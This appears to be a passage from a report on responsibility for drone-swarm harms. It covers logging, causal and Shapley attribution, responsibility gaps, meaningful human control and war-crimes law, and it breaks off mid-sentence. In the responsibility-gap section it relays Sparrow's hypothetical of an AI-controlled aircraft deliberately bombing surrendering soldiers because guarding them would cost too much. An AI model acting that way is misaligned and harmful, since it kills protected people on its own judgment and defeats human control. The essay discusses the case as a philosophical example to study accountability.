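Each drone needs to log the messages it receives as well as those it sends, because a message in the sender's log may never have arrived. The drones also need a shared clock. If two drones' clocks differ by half a second, an investigator could misplace a drone flying at 8 metres per second by 4 metres, or conclude that the wrong drone turned first.

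Even a careful team can lose flight logs. In the hundred-drone trial, Balázs and colleagues could retrieve only 97, so their figure for the closest approach leaves out 294 of the 4,950 pairs of drones, or about 6 percent. This did little harm because no drones collided. After a crash, however, the missing log could easily be the one from the drone that crashed.

The neighbours' logs could fill part of such a gap. Each drone broadcast its identity, a timestamp and its flight data, and at 6 metres per second it moved only 0.6 metres between broadcasts. If its neighbours had stored the broadcasts they received, an investigator could have reconstructed most of its track, but not what its software was calculating.

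### When the logs agree but are wrong

Writing for the Lieber Institute in July 2026, Oktenli calls for a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It should show when a system's sensors disagreed, what probability the software assigned to its conclusion, and whether that conclusion wavered. But Oktenli warns that even a complete and consistent record cannot establish whether the system's observations were true. An enemy could gradually distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, and the drones' logs would still be consistent with one another. Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate duty and calls it "the one more easily forgotten".

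An ordinary fault can have the same effect. If a satellite error affects every drone alike, all twenty logs may show the swarm inside a boundary it has crossed. To discover the error, investigators need evidence from outside the swarm, such as radar data, video from the ground or the helicopter's track. Someone has to arrange for that evidence before the flight.

### Would it have happened anyway?

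Something usually counts as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

The but-for test fails when there are more contributions than necessary. Suppose a swarm of ten drones closes in on a target once six have voted that it is a radar, and eight vote yes because they mistake a lorry for one. If any one of those votes were removed, seven would remain and the drones would still close in. By the but-for test, none of the eight votes caused the drones to close in on the lorry.

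The but-for test also fails when something else would have caused the same harm a moment later. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the test does not count her throw as a cause.

Chockler and Halpern start from a broader definition, in which something can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain other changes. Under this definition, each of the eight votes is a cause, because it would be decisive if two of the others had gone the other way. Further conditions exclude Billy's throw, because his rock never hit the bottle.

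Porter and colleagues' test for a cause, which lawyers call the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), also counts all eight votes as causes, since each is a necessary part of some sufficient set of six. Halpern compares the NESS test with the broader definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Both only separate causes from non-causes, so neither distinguishes a decisive vote from one that was barely needed.

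### One third or one eighth?

Chockler and Halpern measure that difference with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution decisive. With eight yes votes and a threshold of six, two other yes votes would have to change to no. That would leave exactly six, any one of which would decide the result. So *k* is 2, and each yes vote has a degree of 1/3. The two no votes have a degree of 0.

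The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, instead divides a total among the contributors. For the eight votes, it works like this:

1. Put the eight votes in a random order.
2. Change them to no, one at a time.
3. Give the whole share to the vote whose change stops the swarm from closing in. This is always the third, because it reduces the count from six to five.
4. Average the result over all possible orders.

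Every vote is equally likely to be third, so each gets 1/8.

| Yes votes (threshold six) | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

The answers differ because the degree measures how close one vote came to being decisive, whereas the Shapley value divides a total of 1 into eight shares. The eight degrees add up to 2⅔.

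Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, point out another difference. The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group that includes the contributor and could determine the outcome, while the Shapley value takes every such group into account. In their example, players 1 and 3 could determine the outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is two thirds for player 3 and one sixth for each of the others.

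According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the degree of responsibility matches, at least roughly, how people allocate responsibility. It helps compare how critical different contributions were. But the degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly as shares of a repair bill.

Neither fraction helps much in finding the people behind the mistake. If all eight drones misread the lorry because they ran the same recognition software, correcting that software would have changed all eight votes. The software's flaw therefore has a degree of 1. The choice of threshold also has a degree of 1, because the drones would not have closed in if someone had set it at nine. An investigator who counted only votes would miss both of these human decisions.

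### Three causes of the helicopter's detour

The obvious candidate causes in the invented helicopter case are a rule with no hard boundary, the alignment gain setting, and the decision to launch twenty drones. Suppose investigators establish that changing any one of these would have kept the drones out of the helicopter's way. Each then passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

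In practice, the investigators would probably be less certain about the gain. They might find that a higher gain would have prevented the incident in only half of their simulated replays, while a boundary or a smaller group would have prevented it in all of them. In the Shapley calculation, the gain would then matter only when it comes first in the random order, which happens a third of the time, and it would remove only half the risk. Its share would be 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the boundary and the number of drones would get 5/12 each.

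The shares also depend on how the investigators list the causes. If all three changes are certain to work, the maker's two decisions have a combined share of 2/3 and the operator's one decision has 1/3. If the investigators instead treat the maker and the operator as two contributors, each gets 1/2. If they keep the three decisions separate and add the authority's approval as a fourth, each decision gets 1/4, so the operator's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4 although the operator did nothing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that it may not be obvious which variables to include in such a model. Each party to a dispute would have an interest in a list that reduced its own share.

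### Replaying a flight that never happened

These calculations assume that investigators know what would have happened under different decisions. Investigators can try to find out by simulating the flight with one thing changed, but they must let the other drones react to the change.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bodyguard and an assassin. The bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under one influential definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. Under the paper's own definition, which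 takes account of what each person knew when acting, the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

An investigator would make the same mistake by changing one drone's turn and keeping its neighbours' recorded tracks fixed, because in a flock the neighbours would have turned differently too.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several definitions on a card game in which two simulated players form a team. One short game ended in a draw, and 19 different minimal sets of changes would have won it. The researchers then corrected two older definitions that sometimes ignored what a player knew or included unnecessary changes. Across 250 games, the largest resulting shifts in the two players' degrees of responsibility added up to between 50 and 112 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. Two experts with the same complete record could therefore reach very different results if they used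 different definitions.

Even a complete record of the drones' actions may not show what would have happened at a different setting. Suppose the fire service's flock breaks up in half of all flights at the maker's gain, and also in half at a slightly higher one. The same gusts might break it up at both settings, so that the higher gain would have made no difference, or different gusts might break it up at each, so that the higher gain would have prevented the incident. Test flights would show a 50 percent breakup rate at each setting in either case. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by adding an assumption about how chance affects the outcome. Investigators would have to do the same, or measure the gusts and include them in the simulation.

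The calculations can also take a lot of computing. Chockler and Halpern prove that finding the degree of responsibility is hard in general. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a faster search that concentrates on promising sets of changes. The search was tested on a ten-round card game, considering at most four changes at a time. It needed at most 420,000 simulated steps to find the exact degrees, whereas checking every possibility within the same limit could take more than 10 billion.

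The two players in that game made only 20 decisions between them. If twenty drones each choose a new velocity 20 times a second, as drones did in the hundred-drone trial, they make 24,000 choices a minute, and there are about 14 million billion ways to pick four of those. Investigators would do better to test a short list of human decisions, which they also need in order to decide who should be held responsible.

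More computing power does not help if the role of chance is unknown. When the faster search had to estimate the role of chance from the record, its result was within 0.25 of the correct degree for both players in more than 75 percent of runs, but an error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

A newer method separates the ways a decision affected an outcome. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI system jointly treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden one of the AI's recommendations. About 46 percent of this difference came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the direct effect on the patient's condition. A similar analysis of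 a swarm could separate how one drone's turn affected its neighbours' choices from how it affected the drones' physical positions.

### When nobody could have prevented it alone

In the helicopter case, any one of three changes was enough. Changing one decision at a time works poorly when several people would have had to act differently together, as is sometimes the case. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, tested this with four simulated agents that kept choosing the wrong path. The one-at-a-time method assigned each agent blame for the entire loss when any one of them could have prevented it, but assigned no blame when preventing it took two. With the Shapley value, the agents' shares of blame added up to exactly the total loss in both cases.

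But the Shapley value has a weakness of its own. The researchers prove that no method can always do all of the following:

- assign the whole loss;
- blame equal contributors equally;
- give no blame to an agent that made no difference;
- avoid giving an agent more blame when it chooses a better course of action.

The Shapley value meets the first three conditions, so it must sometimes fail the last. In a test with two agents steering the same vehicle, one could override the other's mistakes. The overriding agent's Shapley share of the blame was not lowest when it acted on an accurate picture of its partner. A company that set penalties by Shapley shares could therefore discourage good decisions.

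The researchers also found that when they had to estimate how the agents behaved, using the best estimate usually put too much blame on agents. A more cautious method never gave an agent too much blame, but it left part of the loss unassigned.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider how hard it would have been for the group to coordinate. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each can say that holding back would have changed nothing. The group is still clearly to blame if it could easily have agreed on a limit. Their formula is:

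group blameworthiness = reduction in the chance of harm × (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*

The reduction is how much coordination would have lowered the chance of harm, and *N* sets how much the burden of coordinating counts as an excuse. The Shapley value then divides the result among the members.

In a worked example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, but five members vote no. One of them believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, and that pressure from the whole group could raise this to 95 percent. Given those beliefs, the pressure would have raised the bill's chance of passing from about 54 to 99.8 percent. After the deduction for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.39 and this member's share is 0.073. If the cost of changing this member's vote had been a quarter as large, the share would have been 0.12.

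Someone has to choose the costs and *N*, so the numbers are less precise than they look. The model also allows each person only one action and leaves out legal standards of conduct. It is most useful for showing where people could have coordinated at low cost. In the helicopter case, the operator could have learned from a line in the manual or a phone call that the maker had tested only ten drones. If a reasonable person would have seen the risk, the model makes the maker and operator together highly blameworthy, because coordinating would have had a low cost.

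Some philosophers doubt that such blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who compares a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can split up among the ingredients. The comparison fits a swarm well, because the number of drones launched and the gain alter each other's effects. The Shapley value handles this by averaging each change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. This convention is consistent, but the physics of the flight does not require it.

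### What a causal share leaves out

A large causal share does not mean that someone was at fault. Even the rescue pilot's route has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Fault depends partly on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure, the "degree of blame," which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the person considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

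If the operator thought that launching twenty drones instead of ten had a 1 percent chance of causing an incident like this one, the operator's degree of blame would be 0.01. It would be 0.4 if blame were based on the beliefs of a careful operator who would have put the chance at 40 percent. Chockler and Halpern's formula works with either figure, and they point out that lawyers may argue about which beliefs should count. A court would have to decide what the operator ought to have known, perhaps from the manual and the operator's training.

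Under the original formula, a person's degree of responsibility can fall because they behaved worse. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) give the example of an assassin who poisons a drink and would have poisoned it later if he had not done so the first time. The original formula gives this assassin a degree of 1/2 and gives one with no such backup plan a degree of 1. Their revised formula gives both a degree of 1. Similarly, if a maker's software had two defects and either was enough to send the drones out of the area, the original formula would give each defect a degree of only 1/2.

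Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. The decision to launch twenty drones would have the same causal share whether the operator wanted to reach stranded people before the fire did or to impress a visitor.

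## Can anyone be blamed for what nobody decided?

A person deserves blame for harm done by a swarm only if they helped cause it, could have foreseen it, and could have chosen otherwise. When harm occurs and nobody meets these conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines the gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. A death in a storm leaves no such gap, because few people feel that anyone is responsible for it. A swarm's behaviour is harder to attribute to bad luck, because people built and launched the swarm.

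### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines go on learning after they leave the factory, so their makers and operators cannot predict or control what they will do in a particular situation.
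3. If such a machine does harm, it is therefore unjust to hold its maker or its operator responsible, and there is nobody else.

With an ordinary product, the manual determines who had control. It describes what the product will do, and operators who use the product as instructed accept responsibility for the result. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

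Matthias gives a lift that learns as an example of a machine that breaks this arrangement. The lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. An aircraft under the control of an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

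- **The programmers** are not to blame if they warned buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned so much from experience that they could not predict its choices.
- **The commanding officer** took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does by firing long-range artillery. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
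- **The aircraft** cannot bear blame because nobody could punish it. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and damaging a machine does not.

Sparrow adds the premise that someone must be able to answer for deaths in war, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. The closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control but are too young to be blamed.

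This argument does not apply to today's swarms. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, and a drone that follows a flocking rule has nothing like the capacity to choose that he imagines in his aircraft. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* separates that capacity from "emergent" autonomy, which means only that a robot's behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and on reasoning with probabilities. If a swarm creates a responsibility gap, it must be because people cannot predict what the group will do.

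### What a swarm adds

Matthias argues that learning makes responsibility hard to assign. He treats conventional software as the clear case, because a programmer who has written every line can explain the program, an observer can check the explanation, and any error is the programmer's. The fire service's drones in the helicopter case do not fit this account, because they learned nothing and the surprise came from their interactions under a fixed, readable rule.

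The unpredictability of a swarm that follows a written flocking rule gives its maker a weaker excuse than learning does. A lift that learns in its building changes after the sale, and nobody can test a version that does not exist yet. A written flocking rule does not change after the sale, so the maker can fly twenty drones as often as it likes beforehand and see what they do. Only if the swarm kept learning in service could its maker say both that the drones' combined behaviour was hard to predict and that it had changed since testing.

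Tests of a swarm produce probabilities, such as one breakup in a hundred flights. Matthias argues in a footnote that such figures do not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. This seems too strict. Surgeons and artillery officers are held responsible for decisions whose results they can predict only as probabilities, and nobody excuses them because they could not tell which patient would die or which shell would go astray.

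In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of how the US military and swarm researchers think about control, Hälterlein (2025) concludes that the interactions that make a swarm adaptable also make it dangerous, so designers cannot remove the danger and keep the adaptability. According to Hälterlein, neither careful programming nor a supervisor who can abort the mission will eliminate unintended attacks. That is probably true, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk they could have reduced, even if nobody could have eliminated it.

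Armed forces can choose between centralised and decentralised swarms. Verbruggen's *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) points out that decentralised swarms withstand communication failures better but are less predictable. An armed force that buys a decentralised swarm because it resists jamming has therefore accepted some unpredictability. Few forces have faced that choice in practice, since RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as one operator running many platforms.

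### Many hands

*Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) imagines road traffic in which each car manufacturer, local authority and delivery company controls its own fleet with its own software. The fleets' reactions to one another create a traffic pattern that causes an accident, although every program follows its certified rules. Investigators could audit each program but would find only that it had complied.

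In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, each may have done too little to deserve much blame for it. Suppose that, in the helicopter case, an engineer chose an alignment gain that was only just high enough for ten drones, a manager cancelled the last week of test flights, a technical writer left the number of drones out of the manual, and an official approved the application without asking about that number. Each lapse is minor, and a colleague might normally have caught it. All four people deserve some criticism, but if the helicopter had crashed, mild reprimands would have seemed an inadequate response to the deaths.

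*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report from a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services, lists the excuses that people in such a chain can offer. Quality-assurance staff can say that the system met all its requirements, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted autonomously. An investigator can use some of these excuses to decide whom to question next. If the system met its requirements and still failed, for example, the requirements were inadequate, and the investigator can question whoever wrote them.

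Philosophers disagree about how much of a gap remains. Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that self-driving cars and military robots collaborate with the people who start, supervise and manage them, which leaves much less room for a gap. De Jong (2019) replies in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that worry about a gap is still justified when several people are involved but do not obviously collaborate. The helicopter case fits this description well, since the maker and the operator may never have spoken.

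Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, would stop looking for individual wrongdoers and instead assign duties and forms of accountability across the whole system, based on what is fair and effective. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly attributes responsibility gaps to fragmented institutions rather than to uncertainty about whether machines are agents. This approach should help with future flights, because an authority could make one named person responsible for checking larger groups. It is less satisfying after an accident, because an effective penalty may fall on someone who did little wrong.

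### Blame for an unexamined risk

A driver who crashes while too drunk to steer is still responsible, because they chose to drink before driving. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain how people can be responsible for something they could not control at the time. Much the same is true of ignorance, so the maker of the fire service's drones cannot excuse itself by saying that it never tested twenty of them together.

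Matthias and Sparrow both allow for this reply. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning of its dangers, and Sparrow clears programmers of blame only if they were not negligent. A responsibility gap therefore arises only if everyone involved took reasonable care.

Even then, the blame may not match the harm. Suppose two makers skip the same test. One maker's drones cause a fatal helicopter crash, and the other's never meet a helicopter. The makers were equally careless, so if blame depends only on carelessness, they deserve equal blame, which many of the victims' relatives would find hard to accept.

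Some failures, such as the hidden defect in the positioning chips, would get past every reasonable check, and perhaps nobody would be to blame for them. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents, whose cost society spreads through insurance and taxes. Sparrow accepts it in war too, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Drone swarms probably aren't such weapons, at least while outdoor tests are so rare that most failures would be traceable to a skipped check. As testing improves, accidents should become rarer, but a larger share of them will be nobody's fault.

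### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could agree before the flight to answer for whatever happens. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous robots do, even if that agreement is the person's only link to the robots' actions. In the fire service, that person might be the chief officer.

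The chief's signature would settle who has to explain, apologise or resign. It might also prevent accidents, because a chief who must answer for the swarm has good reason to ask how many drones the maker tested. But signing does not make a careful chief guilty. If a hidden defect causes a crash, the chief owes the victims an explanation but has not wronged them.

The arrangement is also unfair unless the person can refuse to sign. A junior operator who signs because the job requires it would take the blame without having any say over the tests. Longo warns of this, using Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the system absorbs the blame for failures of the wider organisation. Longo also cites research on what people need to oversee a system effectively, including the power to change what happens and access to the relevant information. An operator who has signed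 but cannot reach the drones behind a ridge lacks that power.

### Blaming the company

Blaming the drone maker as a whole company might solve the problem of many hands. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. A drone maker whose managers discuss test results and decide what to sell seems to meet these conditions.

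A group's judgement can also differ from that of every member. Suppose three managers agree that the company must test larger groups if customers will fly twenty drones and twenty might behave differently from ten. They then vote:

| | Will customers fly twenty? | Might twenty behave differently? | Must we test more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
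| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's answers are consistent, but majorities accept each of the two reasons for more tests and reject the tests themselves. The company could avoid the contradiction by having the managers vote only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. If it has no such procedure, it has a fault that is hard to blame on any one manager.

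This does not help when the maker, the fire service and the aviation authority have each done something slightly wrong, because they have no shared procedure for making decisions. Da Silva notes that philosophers have also claimed to find responsibility gaps in companies and governments, so blaming an organisation may only raise the same problem again.

### Could the swarm be a group agent?

According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, List has argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents and give them a certain form of moral and legal responsibility. A swarm that votes seems like a candidate, because six of ten drones voting yes can commit all ten to an action that no single drone selected.

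Under List and Pettit's conditions, such a swarm has limited control over what it does but cannot judge it. The software compares a count of votes with a threshold, and nothing in it represents an action as right or wrong. If the drones' votes contradicted one another as the managers' did, the contradiction would remain unless a programmer had written a check for it.

It is also unclear what could be blamed afterwards. The ten drones may never fly together again, and the same software may run on ten others the next day. Grounding them would inconvenience the fire service without making any drone suffer. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because of its history.

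### Is anything missing?

*Tragic Choices* summarises Daniel Tigard's argument that there is no responsibility gap. He thinks nothing is missing if a human is responsible for what a machine did, or if neither a human nor the machine is a fitting target for blame, because in that case the demand for a culprit was unfounded. The argument works against anyone who thinks there must be a culprit. But Da Silva's definition concerns what people feel someone should bear, so Tigard would still have to convince them that they are wrong to expect more of people who launch a swarm than of people caught in a storm.

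Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. They prefer to discuss "control gaps", in which an agent exercises less causal control than morality requires. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. The helicopter case gives both views some support. The drones' rule was simple, and the most obvious failure was that nobody had given the swarm a boundary.

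*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons do create an accountability gap. It responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the mistakes of these weapons with those of human soldiers. Heller's comparison is a fair test, because if the gap were just as common when soldiers make the decisions, it would be no special reason to avoid machines.

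Blame is also only part of what can be missing. Longo sets out four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identified in 2021. The examples here are from the helicopter case:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to others | The maker cannot tell the pilot why the drones spread out |
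| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The authority cannot say why it approved any number of drones |
| Active responsibility | A person aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody has the job of checking larger groups |

Tigard's argument is mainly about culpability. The lack of active responsibility may matter more in practice, because it exists before the flight, when someone can still fix it.

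### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to prevent such gaps through design. Diplomats and campaigners were already demanding "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person at the controls is not enough, and that a system must also meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

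**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what it would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

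The fire service's drones also passed their tests by accident. Groups of ten stayed in the search area because they stayed together, not because their rule responded to a boundary, so they failed the tracking condition even on the flights that went well.

A swarm can also fail to track a reason even when each drone seems to act in line with it. Suppose each drone keeps 50 metres away from any helicopter, but twenty drones spread across a narrow valley and leave no way through. The distance is meant to let the helicopter pass, but no drone checks whether the group is blocking its route.

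The reasons behind a swarm's behavior need not be the operator's. Verbruggen compares two missile systems. Commanders using the naval system Aegis set limits for each mission on what it may do, whereas Patriot operators choose between modes that others have programmed. Verbruggen reports the argument that Aegis reflects the intent of the commander, and Patriot that of its designers and testers. A swarm with a fixed set of plays, like Perdix, is closer to Patriot. If a play turns out to be wrong for a mission, its designers have more to explain than an operator who had no better play to choose.

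**Tracing** requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects. It isn't enough for one person to understand the first and another the second. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody means any harm. The helicopter case could easily have been like this, with a maker who knew about the ten-drone tests and an operator who expected to answer for the flight.

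For a swarm, the person has to understand how the group behaves as well as the rule each drone follows. An operator with reliable figures for how often twenty drones stay together, and in what wind, would probably know enough without being able to predict each drone's path. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A fire crew cannot run a series of twenty-drone trials when it is called to a fire, so the maker has to supply the figures.

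In an armed swarm, the person also needs to understand the composition rule. As Oktenli points out in an article for the Lieber Institute, engineers and commanders choose this rule long before the flight, and their choice determines who can later be held responsible.

Hälterlein doubts that ideas built around an individual in control can fit military swarms. In the American military writing Hälterlein analyses, commanders set the goals, leave the execution to the swarm, and try to keep it near the "edge of chaos", where it adapts best. Major John Schmitt, who led a revision of the Marine Corps's command doctrine in the 1990s, spoke of keeping the whole organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'". Hälterlein concludes that agency is spread across people and machines and that the law needs new ways to deal with this, but admits there is no easy answer to what those should be.

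However, tracking and tracing do not require direct control, so a commander who influences a swarm only through goals and limits could satisfy both. The "edge of chaos" also resembles the critical region in the Bordeaux flights, and someone chooses to operate a swarm there.

Longo agrees that responsibility does not need continuous control, and draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie's comparison of responsibility to taking part in traffic. Responsible people can generally recognise the reasons that matter, respond to them within their role, and answer to others for how they did so. Reviews after each mission should therefore distinguish overload, culpable wrongdoing and reasonable disagreement about the rules. For example, an operator who recalled the drones too late because forty alerts arrived at once needs a better display, while one who ignored the alerts to finish the shift early deserves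 blame. An operator who kept the drones searching because a family was still missing may have had a good reason to disagree with the recall rule.

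## Who answers for an armed swarm under the law of war?

International humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces fight, binds people and states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations' group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that this law places no obligations on machines. If an armed swarm kills civilians, lawyers therefore have to ask whether a state broke its obligations, whether someone committed a crime, and whether a superior let it happen.

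Suppose the ten drones from the radar search are armed and may attack once they detect a quorum. Their messages again carry no identity numbers. Four of them mistake a lorry for the radar, and one drone counts their repeated messages as a quorum and destroys the lorry, killing four farm workers. Every drone has followed its rule, and nobody meant to hit a lorry.

### The state that launched the swarm

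A state is responsible under international law if conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its obligations. This test, set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, does not generally require intent or carelessness. The attack on the lorry is easy to attribute to the state, however strangely the swarm behaved, because the state's soldiers launched the drones. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do.

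Unexpected behaviour may still help the state to argue that it broke no obligation. Many rules on attacks require only what is feasible, or depend on what the attackers expected. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a violation. The army could say that it tested the drones properly and had no reason to expect a false quorum. That defence would be weak here, because the miscounting follows from leaving out the identity numbers, and researchers have published work on the problem. It would be much stronger if the cause were a hardware defect that no test had revealed.

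### The officer who gave the order

A conviction for a war crime requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted "know" to require near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough. The officer who launched the swarm meant to destroy a radar and did not expect the swarm to hit a lorry, so a prosecutor could not prove this crime.

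The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The trial judges held that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. By that standard, an officer might be guilty if they had seen the swarm attack the wrong vehicles in tests and launched it over a busy road anyway. An officer who never asked for the test results might be merely negligent, which would not be enough.

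The ICC's standard is hard to apply to a weapon whose errors are known only as probabilities. Suppose tests show a 5 percent chance per mission that the swarm attacks a civilian vehicle. Over 60 missions, the chance of at least one such attack is about 95 percent. A prosecutor might argue that an officer who ordered all 60 knew that civilians would die. The defence would reply that the officer did not expect a wrong attack on the day it happened. The law is unclear on which view a court should take.

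The programmer is even harder to convict. Someone who deliberately wrote software to attack civilian lorries could share the guilt of whoever used it. But an engineer who left out the identity numbers to save memory made a design error, perhaps a careless one, years before the attack and without meaning to help anyone commit a crime.

### The superior who did not stop it

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a military commander guilty because of other people's crimes. It applies if:

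- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew that they were committing or about to commit it or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and it seems to fit a commander who never asked how the swarm behaved, but in the lorry case there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The launching officer lacked the necessary intent. Treating the drones as the commander's "forces" would not supply a crime either, because a drone has no intentions.

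Article 28 is easier to apply when a human subordinate is guilty. Suppose the officer learns that the swarm attacks nearly every lorry it meets, but keeps launching it over a civilian road. A colonel who receives the same reports and does nothing could then be guilty too. The test is stricter for a civilian superior, such as a defence ministry official, because the prosecutor must prove that the official knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

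Unexpected group behaviour is thus a better defence for individuals than for states. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study from a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines how responsibility would work in practice, which policy debates have largely neglected. Oktenli's Lieber Institute article credits the study with four reasons why accountability is difficult:

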